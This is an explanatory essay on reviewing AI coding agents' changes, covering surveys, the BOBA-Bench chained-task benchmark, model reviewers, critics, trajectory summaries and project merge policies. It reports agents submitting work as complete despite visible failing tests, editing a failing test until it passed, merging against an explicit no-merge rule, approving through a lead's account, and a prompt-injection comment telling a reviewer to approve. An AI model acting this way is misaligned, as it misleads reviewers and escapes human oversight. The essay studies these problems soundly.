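*3100 Opinions* tries to explain how these pressures affect reviews. Its researchers used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads into recurring claims, then built a causal model from them by hand. The model has 26 factors and 67 links between them. One part of it is a vicious circle:

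```
more code to review  →  shallower reading  →  fewer faults found
                               ↓
              reviewers learn less about the code
                               ↓
                   the next review is harder
```

Reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely, and a rule that requires careful review of risky changes can have the same effect. The effect of such rules on how long pull requests wait is disputed. They may shorten the wait if they let routine changes through quickly, and lengthen it if they apply to every change.

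The paper describes what practitioners believe and presents it as a theory for others to test. It is most useful for explaining why two teams can have opposite experiences with the same agent. A team that uses the time it saves to read changes carefully may come to know its code better, while a team that uses that time to start more agents may lose track of its code.

### Passing tests and polished descriptions

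Practitioners in *3100 Opinions* also worry that AI-written code looks so clean that reviewers relax. The same could be true of a row of passing tests or a confident description. Rahman and colleagues came near this question when they asked how willing people would be to accept a change that had passed CI without further explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change, with CI passing | Written by a person | Written by AI |
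|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Several operations running at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers say they rely on a CI pass for routine work but hardly at all for security or complex features, whoever wrote the code. The gap between the two columns is probably exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and asked about *human* explanation, which may have prompted people to want some. Both columns also assume that CI passed, so the table can't show how much the pass changed anyone's mind.

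*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.2% of respondents consider their own reasoning through critical cases enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Respondents also said they rely less on test coverage for AI-written changes. If they review this way in practice, they are guarding against cases where an agent's code and tests are based on the same misreading.

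But people don't always review as they intend to. Only a fifth of the respondents said they would probably accept an AI-written refactoring without further explanation, while some projects in *3100 Opinions* merged 41% of agents' refactorings with no recorded human review. These are different people and projects, and some of the maintainers may have read the code without leaving a record, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone misreported, but it is a reason to treat the survey answers as intentions.

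*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The accompanying information randomly described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it.

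Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may have overlooked the label, so the result might not hold elsewhere. The study also measured ratings, not how many planted bugs people found. Singh and colleagues did measure mistakes in an experiment with 385 developers, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The label again had no clear effect, but people accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

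Neither experiment varied whether the tests passed or how confident the description sounded. Such cues plausibly matter, because the effect of seniority shows that information about a change can affect how experienced engineers judge the code itself. The language models that Advani tested as judges gave agents more credit for confident wording, but people may not respond the same way. To find out, researchers could give reviewers the same faulty change with and without a report of passing tests, and compare how many approve it.

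## What a check from outside the agent adds

A passing test or a confident report from an agent would matter less to a reviewer who had a verdict the agent couldn't influence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how agents do without such a verdict and how much they improve with one.

### Twenty requests in a row

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task in a program that people wrote. BOBA-Bench gives it a chain of 20 tasks, each starting from the code the agent left after the one before. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains from 140 open-source Python projects, each from a stretch of one project's history. For each task, a language model wrote a description based on the tests that the project's developers had added at that point. The agent sees the description but never the tests.

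Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the code and the Git history. After it submits, a separate container runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, and the agent doesn't see the results. A wrong change that the agent submits as complete is a silent miss, and the next request builds on it.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. These are four of them, with the average of all ten:

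| Model | Requests completed | Chains correct at the end | Chains with no failure at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Average of ten | 74.1% | 51.4% | 39.6% |

The first column makes the agents' work on each request look worse than it was, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request still fails. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests.

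Much of the drop from requests to chains comes from small failure rates compounding. The agents complete about 95% of requests given one at a time, and an agent with a 5% chance of failing each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Cuadron and Gupta find that a constant failure rate predicts the last column to within three percentage points for every model. So the 51% doesn't show that agents write worse code as a chain goes on. Their low rate of recovery is more worrying, since only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

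In 44% of cases, the first failure in a chain broke something that had worked before. One example comes from Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that change how Python treats a function, and each could register a command on its own. Request 9 was to make the three work together on one function. GPT-5.6, now in a new conversation, saw in the history that the decorators were new and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them, and they no longer worked alone. The project's own application tests all passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

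The agent's task would be easier in a real project, because the tests for an accepted feature normally stay in the repository. In a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests visible to the agent. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with usable results.

### Who wrote the earlier code, and whether anyone had checked it

Agents might do badly on chains because their own code is hard to build on, even when it's correct. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written all the earlier changes in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying each change until it passed the hidden tests.

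Across eleven models, success on the agent's own code averaged just 1 point lower than on human code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This comparison covers only places where the agent eventually got its earlier work right, and each model had 40 to 64 projects where it never did.

The researchers then let agents continue from a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so that the old mistake didn't count twice:

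| Model | Next request fails after checked work | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same requests fail on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last column accounts for the possibility that requests following a miss are harder. Harder requests seem to explain about half of the increase for Fable 5 and a little over a third for GPT-6 Astra. The rest, 9 to 19 points depending on the model, comes from building on broken code, although Fable 5's 9 points could be due to chance.

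Suppose nobody notices that the online shop's return form counts 14 days from the order, and the next agent has to add an email that tells customers how many days they have left. The agent will probably reuse the existing calculation, and then the form and the email will both be wrong in the same way.

### A passing run just before submission

The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a submission was correct, whereas in the earlier Bayes calculation it more than doubled the odds. That calculation used the agents' first checks, while Cuadron and Gupta looked at the state just before submission, when an agent has already fixed whatever its tests could reveal. The testing itself may well have improved the code.

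They also compared 300 silent misses with 300 accepted submissions from an earlier set of runs. The last test run had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the accepted submissions. In at least 43 of the misses, the agent's own output had mentioned a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the last mention of that test before the agent submitted still showed a failure.

### Ten models as reviewers

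A team could instead have a second agent review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by taking 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and pairing each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. A reviewer worked in a fresh container, where it could run the program and write tests, and could make up to 60 model calls. It wasn't told which model had written the code, and it didn't have the hidden tests.

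| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs where it got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

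The test was probably harder than ordinary review, because every wrong implementation had already got past its author and the easy mistakes were gone. Some implementations were wrong only because they broke an earlier feature. Cuadron and Gupta don't print the reviewers' instructions, so it's unclear whether the reviewers knew about earlier features. A reviewer who knew only the latest request would have seen nothing wrong with the rewritten decorators in Cleo.

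Some of the "wrong" code may also have been a reasonable interpretation of the request. When a model re-examined doubtful failures from the whole benchmark, it attributed 795 of 4,787 to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. But neither problem explains why the strict models rejected about half of the *correct* code.

Models can do much better on other material. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, though they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The BOBA-Bench result is therefore strong evidence about mistakes that an agent's own checks miss, but weaker evidence about machine review in general.

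### Why another model is only partly independent

Having a different model review the code removes one bias, which is that models accept their own wrong code more often than other models' wrong code. In BOBA-Bench, OpenAI's three models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'.

However, different models make some of the same mistakes. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failure was on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions were independent. Part of the overlap must come from requests that are hard for all models. But in Cleo, four other models broke the same two tests as GPT-5.6, probably because the description of request 9 didn't mention decorators used alone. A second model that reads the same incomplete description can easily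 fill the gap in the same way.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate the effect of a fresh session from the effect of a different model. The study used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which isn't a significant difference. One fresh Claude review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of runs because its origin was uncertain.

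The relative strength of the two models also matters a great deal. For *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version:

| Author | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
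|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's wrong solutions and broke 13 correct ones. Having GPT-5.5 review its own solutions produced most of the improvement that Claude's review of them did. Claude alone solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost. On these problems, a team with access to both models would have done best to let the stronger one write the code.

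*The End of Code Review* argues for replacing human reviewers but concedes that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. It also warns of prompt injection, where text inside the code manipulates the model that reads it. For example, an attacker could add a comment that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change.

### What two words can repair

Cuadron and Gupta also tested giving the agent minimal feedback from an outside check. Whenever the hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent got one chance to repair its work before the next request. It started the repair in a new conversation, with the original request and a message that external verification had failed, but no hint about what was wrong.

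Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test at some point. That share rose by 3 to 9 points, probably because an agent in a new conversation has to work out again how the code fits together.

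A fresh start alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers restarted three models on the same broken code without the message, the next request failed about as often as before, or more often. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as after checked work. But the mistakes the agents repaired may have been the less serious ones.

The message was always true because it came from the hidden tests, and few reviewers are that reliable. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent two models false alarms at random. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct code it reviewed, so its verdicts would probably be a poor source for this message, while the lenient reviewers would seldom send it.

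Telling the agent which tests had failed worked much better. The agent saw only their names:

| Misses repaired | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Verification failed", up to four times | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 44.5% | 37.1% |

The repairs with named tests also broke other tests more often, in about 12% of attempts compared with 5% to 7% for the bare message. Still, a name such as `test_return_ten_days_after_delivery` gives the agent a fact about the expected result that it can't get by rereading its own code. A reviewer can give the same kind of fact in a sentence, such as "I tried to return a lamp ten days after it arrived, and the shop refused."

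BOBA-Bench has limits besides the doubtful tests. All the projects are in Python, and half had at most 424 lines of code when their first chain began. Language models wrote and audited the descriptions, and no person has reviewed them yet. The hidden tests also can't measure whether code is readable or does what a user would want.

### What companies report about their AI reviewers

Dedicated review products are more elaborate than the reviewers in BOBA-Bench, and their makers publish much better results. In Anthropic's product, several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the product flagged problems in 84% of the company's pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with under 50. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026)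 reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

Cursor measures its product, Bugbot, by the share of the bugs it reports that developers fix before merging. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, puts this at 78%, up from 52% in July 2025. Five competing products scored between 31% and 63% on the same measure. Cursor ran this comparison itself, on public repositories, and a language model decided whether a developer had addressed each comment. Cursor also says the average number of bugs Bugbot reports per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7 between July 2025 and January 2026.

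These figures are rough estimates of how often the tools' reports are right. An engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and a developer or her agent may change the code in response to a comment even if there was no bug. None of the figures measures how many bugs the tools missed, which a reviewer needs to know when a tool reports nothing.

The products can still be useful even if they miss a lot, because they point to a specific line and a specific problem. A developer can check such a claim in a few minutes, which she can't do with an overall "accept". Anthropic seems to take a similar view, since its tool reports findings without approving or blocking the pull request. Cursor's tool can also propose a repair, which its agents test in their own virtual machines. According to Cursor, developers merge over 35% of these repairs.

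### Critics that run the program

The best evidence for machine review comes from an experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In four of them, a separate model called a critic started in a fresh session with the task and the agent's changes. The critic could run the program and its own tests but was not allowed to edit the work. The agent then revised the work using the critic's findings.

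| Best design of each kind | Command-line tasks solved | Issues in Python projects solved |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| The agent has to recheck its own work | 61.1% | 77.2% |
| A critic checks it | 64.6% | 77.5% |

Review by a critic was only slightly better than self-checking on the Python issues, but it was much cheaper. It added at most 25% to the cost on the command-line tasks and 4% on the Python issues. The best self-checking results came from making agents continue after they had declared the work finished, which added roughly 50% to 75% to the cost.

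In one task, an agent had to translate a program from COBOL into Python. The translation passed the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a negative amount and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the original didn't. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the hidden tests.

Critics may have helped here, when reviewers did so badly in BOBA-Bench, because the agents could test the critics' findings themselves. Reviewers in both experiments could run the code, but BOBA-Bench scored them on a yes-or-no verdict. An agent may lose only a little time checking a false finding, and a true one comes with a failure that the agent can reproduce.

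Zhang and colleagues also tested critics on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a sales dashboard. People compared the results with those of an agent without any added check, without knowing which was which. The scores below are the share of comparisons won minus the share lost:

| What the critic received | Visual inspection not required | Visual inspection required |
|---|---|---|
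| Task and changes | +21.2 points | +23.8 points |
| Task, changes and the agent's trajectory | +13.2 points | +21.6 points |

Requiring the critic to look at the running program helped in both cases, particularly when it also had the trajectory. With only 18 visual tasks, though, the 2.6-point gain in the first row could easily be chance. A critic that reads an agent's account of successful checks may be less likely to look at the program unless required to, but the experiment doesn't establish that. On the command-line tasks, critics with the trajectory did better than those without it.

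Every critic used Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a fresh session from the benefit of a different model. Even with the best critic, the agents failed more than a third of the command-line tasks.

### Pull requests that only machines reviewed

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues report that projects merged 45.20% of the ag
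pull requests that only review tools had commented on (127 of 281), and 68.37% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176). They conclude that review tools shouldn't replace human reviewers.

The merge rates don't show that machine review caused the difference, though the advice may still be good. A person who comments on a pull request has already taken an interest in it. Many of the pull requests with only automatic comments may have had no human ones because no maintainer wanted the change. The tools in this sample also never approved anything, so a person still had to decide to merge. If a tool had found serious faults, a low merge rate would be a good result.

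Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for part of the gap, because in 60.2% of the 98 machine-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they didn't count noisy comments in merged pull requests, which might have had just as many. GitHub's security scanner, the most common tool, reviewed 36 of the 98, and it isn't designed to assess whether a change is worth having. The researchers also note that correlation doesn't imply causation.

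### Five checks, from least to most independent

How independent a check is depends mostly on who decided what the correct result should be, and whether they did so before seeing the agent's code. No study has compared all five of these checks on the same changes, so the order is a judgment:

| Check | Who decides the correct result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same model in a fresh session | The same model, from the same request | It misreads the request again |
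| 2. Another model | A different model, from the same request | Both models fill a gap in the request the same way |
| 3. Tests written from the specification beforehand | Whoever writes the tests, before the code exists | The author of the tests misreads the specification |
| 4. The project's existing tests | People who worked on the project earlier | The tests don't cover the new feature |
| 5. A person using the program | Somebody who knows what it is for | She tries only a few cases |

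A fresh session starts without the agent's code and reasoning in view, which helped models detect 25% of faults instead of 14% in the earlier test-writing experiment. Using a different model is only slightly better, because models share some errors. A different model that is much weaker than the one that wrote the code can do more harm than a fresh session of the original model.

The value of tests written beforehand depends on who chooses the expected results. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the descriptions alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites. The rest would have led agents to change code that already worked. If a person who knows the requirement chooses the expected results, tests written beforehand are better evidence about a new feature than anything already in the project.

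Existing tests generally rank higher because the agent's reading of the task couldn't have influenced the people who wrote them. These tests can also check thousands of cases in minutes, as they did in the Bun port. They are well suited to catching the most common first failure in BOBA-Bench, where a change breaks an old feature, but they usually don't check whether the new feature is correct.

A person who uses the program can judge the new feature against what the shop promised. She won't notice a fault that appears only when two customers use the shop at once, and none of these studies measured how many faults people find this way. But the misread return policy could get past every other check in the table, because the request is ambiguous enough to mislead two models and a shop that never accepted returns online has no old tests for them. Someone who knows the policy could catch the mistake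 just by trying to return a lamp ten days after it arrived.

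## What evidence a reviewer can ask for before merging

A developer running several agents can't try every change by hand, so she has to decide what evidence to ask for and where to spend her own time. Today she usually gets a diff, CI results and the agent's description. A research proposal from November 2026 would add a short summary of what the agent did, taken from its trajectory.

### A summary drawn from the trajectory

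Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, start from what reviewers want to know. They take seven needs from an earlier study of 900 review discussions and add four that agents' changes make more pressing. They then rate how far a trajectory can meet these needs. In simplified form, the ratings are:

| Reviewer's question | Answered by the trajectory? | What the record contains |
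|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and prompt produced this? | Directly | Data about the session |
| How did the agent check the change? | Partly | Commands and test results |
| Does the description match the work? | Partly | The agent's claims and its recorded actions |
| Why did the agent do it this way? | Partly | The reasoning it wrote before each edit |
| What other code matters here? | Partly | Files it read but didn't change |
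| Was the change necessary? | Partly | Whether it saw a failure before its first edit |
| Was there a better solution? | Partly | Edits it tried and reversed |
| What else could the change affect? | Partly | Whether it looked for other uses of the edited code |
| Should this be several pull requests? | Partly | Groups of edits with separate goals |
| Does this need a specialist? | Not at all | Nothing |

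"Partly" means that the reviewer has to interpret the record. For example, if an agent found three places that call `delivery_fee` and opened only one, the reviewer has a reason to look at the other two but doesn't know whether anything is wrong there. Even a direct answer only means that the information exists.

The reviewer could read the whole trajectory instead, but the median session in the earlier study of agents' reports had 59 actions, and a single test run can print hundreds of lines. More material doesn't always help models that review code, either. Estes and colleagues cite one study in which the full trajectory didn't give the best balance between catching wrong changes and avoiding rejection of correct ones, and another in which the agent's reasoning could mislead models that judged its work.

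The proposed program would sort the agent's steps by fixed rules and write a comment short enough to read beside the diff. Each item in the comment would cite the step it came from, and a checker would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The comment would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation. The program would also have to remove passwords and internal addresses before posting anything.

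Some maintainers already welcome contributors' raw transcripts. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source assistant OpenClaw, calls them "incredibly valuable" because they show how someone arrived at a change.

### Four facts about every test

The proposal's rule for tests seems the most useful part. Along with the result of each check, the summary would state:

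- what the check ran
- whether it was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent wrote
- whether it ran after the last edit
- whether the agent changed it between runs.

For a change to the shop's delivery fee, the summary might contain these lines:

```
Step 24   test_fees.py       project's tests         1 of 12 failed
Step 27   test_fees.py       edited by the agent
Step 31   fees.py            last edit
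Step 33   test_fees.py       project's tests         12 of 12 passed
Step 34   check_monaco.py    written by the agent    passed
```

"All tests pass" would also be accurate, but it would leave out that the agent edited a failing test before it passed. The reviewer now knows about that edit, so she'll open it first. For the faulty return form, the summary would show that the agent wrote the only test of the return period, so she would at least know which test to check.

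A test can also meet all four conditions and pass for the wrong reason. Gao describes an attempt to repair Django's wrapper for program output. The wrapper ignored calls to `flush()`, which should send out any waiting text at once. An agent made the wrapper flush after every write, but left `flush()` itself broken. The project's test does roughly this:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
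stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The test's last line checks only that a flush happened at some point, and each of the two writes had already caused one. The repair passed this test and all the other official checks in the study. But when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called `flush()`, nothing happened. The repair also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush function, although these outputs had worked before. A summary would have correctly reported that an unchanged project test passed after the last edit. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to read the test alongside the diff and ask which line of the change made it pass.

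Nobody has yet measured whether such summaries help. Estes and colleagues plan to give reviewers the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted evidence, and to count how often each group approves incorrect changes.

### Three changes on one morning

Suppose three of the shop's agents finish before noon. The first has corrected the telephone hours on the contact page. The second has built a form that lets customers change an order's delivery address. The third has written a database migration that moves customers' addresses into a separate table so that each customer can save several. All three pull requests have passing tests and a clear description.

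Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. Wrong telephone hours annoy a few callers, and anyone can correct them in a minute. A faulty form could send a parcel to a stranger. The migration could damage 40,000 customer records, and every developer at the shop will work with the new table for years.

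| | Telephone hours | Address form | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads | The one changed line | The rules for who may change which order, and the agent's tests | Every line, including the script that undoes it |
| She reruns | Nothing | The agent's demonstration, on the final commit | The migration, on a copy of the real database |
| She tries by hand | Nothing | Three cases of her own | Several unusual accounts, and restoring a backup |
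| She leaves to CI | Whether the site still builds | Old features | Whether the program works with the new table |

CI can't check whether the shop answers the phone until five or until six, so the reviewer compares the changed line with the request and merges it. She would take longer over a text change that extended the return period from 14 days to 30, because customers could hold the shop to it.

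For the form, the agent recorded itself moving an order from Lyon to Paris. The developer checks the recording against the earlier questions and finds that the important cases are missing, so she tries them herself. She logs in as one customer and enters another customer's order number in the page's address, a request the shop should refuse. She moves an order from Lyon to Brussels, which should raise the delivery fee to 12 euros. She also tries to change an order that the warehouse has already packed. She then reads the code that checks permissions, because she tested only one way of reaching someone else's order. She barely looks at the layout code, since she has just seen the page.

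CI is least helpful for the migration because the test database contains a few invented customers with complete addresses. She runs the migration on a private copy of the real data and keeps the old address column, so that she can compare the two:

```
SELECT count(*)
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN addresses a ON a.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.address IS NOT NULL
  AND a.text IS DISTINCT FROM c.address;
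```

This counts the customers whose old address is missing from the new table or differs from it. The count should be 0, but suppose it's 312. She looks at a few of them and finds that the agent's script skipped every address without a postcode. The shop didn't require postcodes until 2019. She sends the change back with this finding and asks the agent to keep the old column for a month after the release, so that any mistake she has missed is much easier to repair.

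The form fills in the customer's saved address from that old column, so she merges the form first, has the third agent rebase the migration, and reruns the tests on the combined code.

A rough calculation shows why she should divide her time so unevenly:

```
value of a review = chance of an error × cost of the error
                    × share of errors the review would catch

telephone hours:    2% ×     50 euros × 90% =     0.90 euros
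migration:         10% × 20,000 euros × 50% = 1,000.00 euros
```

These numbers are invented, and a real team could only guess at its own. If an hour of her time costs 60 euros, the first review is worth about a minute of it, and the second could justify 16 hours. She can stop well before that, once further checks would find little more.

### What published policies require

Few teams seem to have written rules for reviewing agents' code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) cites a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 14% reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

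The November 2026 version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has unusually detailed rules on testing. An AI assistant that finds a bug must normally also write a fix, build it and verify that it works. If it couldn't build or test the fix, it must "say so explicitly". Under the same policy, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", which certify a contributor's right to submit the code. A person must add the tag, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

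The kernel's testing rules cover bug fixes but not new features. They let the assistant verify a fix by repeating its analysis instead of running a test case, so it could repeat its own misreading and still comply. They also don't require the submitter to show who wrote a test.

Disclosure rules are less settled. The August version of the Linux kernel policy still required the line "Assisted-by: LLM", but the November version does not. The kernel's separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggest that contributors name their tools, include their prompts and explain how they tested the change.

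LLVM, a large compiler project, introduced a policy on AI-generated contributions in January 2026, as Rudra reported in *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (2026). Contributors "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before they ask anyone else to review it. They must also label substantial AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval.

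LLVM's policy sets no standard for test evidence, and maintainers can't see whether a contributor read the code. The policy does praise one pull request for including a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether optimized code still does what the original did. That's a good model for other projects because, as with Bun's old test suite, the agent doesn't decide what counts as correct.

AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, requires a test plan in every pull request and 80% test coverage for backend changes, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. The plan is probably more useful, because a reviewer can see from it that, for example, nobody tried a foreign address, which a coverage figure wouldn't show.

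Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* sets out rules for an agent that can approve other agents' work. A team chooses the highest risk level the agent may approve, and the agent must refuse if Cursor's review tools report a problem that needs a person. A pull request can't loosen the approval rules for itself, because the agent applies the rules as they were before the change. According to Cursor's documentation, the feature "does not replace a full code review".

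Each team has to decide what other evidence to require, such as a recording or a test by somebody other than the author. The approving agent treats missing reviews inconsistently. It withholds approval if a review tool starts on the latest commit but doesn't finish within about eight minutes, but it decides without the review if the tool never starts. A team that relies on the review tool should therefore require its review separately in GitHub.

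### Does a person have to approve every merge?

Cursor wants agents to eventually "merge PRs, manage rollouts, and monitor production", according to Nelle and Robbins. In a 2026 talk reported by Arize, Cursor's John Gilhuly estimated that 30% to 40% of pull requests in Cursor's ecosystem already merge without human review. It's unclear whether this estimate includes Cursor's customers.

Cursor's main argument is that assigning reviewers by file path misdirects their attention. Many teams do this, so a safe reorganization of 50 files needs the same approval as a three-line change to critical code. *Agentic codeowners* (Zakariasson, 2026) reports that low-risk changes at Cursor sat in queues while high-risk ones got too little attention. On Cursor's view, a developer who doesn't have to approve a change to telephone hours has more time to review a migration.

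PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The feature follows a system at Meta that merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

Other large projects also require a person to understand the change. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* expects reviewers to "double-check the work of a human, not the output of a tool". Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, requires two committers (people with permission to merge) to vouch for every change, and the author can be one of them. Anyone who submits changes they don't understand risks losing that permission.

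These projects worry partly about quality, which better models could improve, but they also have needs that better models wouldn't meet. LLVM argues that reviewing contributions trains future maintainers, which doesn't happen when a contributor just passes the review comments to a model. The kernel project needs someone who can legally certify the code.

Cursor would accept different evidence than Mozilla or LLVM would. Its system relies on CI, security checks, a risk score and sometimes a recording. Arize recommends that teams also track missed faults, rollbacks and cases where people overrule the system, but gives no such figures for Cursor. At Mozilla and LLVM, test results can support a change, but its author must also be able to explain it.

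A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the code. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article about Manji's audit of Bashi AI, reports that for 71 of 263 merges, the only approvals were ones an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as his. He had kept no record of which ones he had decided himself, so even he couldn't tell afterwards.

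A written rule may not be enough to stop agents from merging. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) reports that he told his agents never to merge, but one did on 24 September. Four days later he removed their merge permission on the server, and no agent has merged since. Giving agents separate accounts without permission to approve or merge would make it much clearer who made each decision.

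The case for automatic approval is strongest for changes like the telephone hours, but it depends on recognizing them. The shop's first delivery fix added a single character, so a model could easily rate it as low risk, although it changed what some customers pay. A team could test its risk scores by having people review a random sample of automatically approved changes after the merge. If careful reviewers found no faults in 100 of them, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% were faulty:

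```
chance of finding none in 100 if 3% are faulty = 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048
```

Evidence from a reviewed sample of changes might persuade a team mainly concerned with faults, but it wouldn't satisfy a team that wants somebody to understand every change, because nobody would have read the changes outside the sample.
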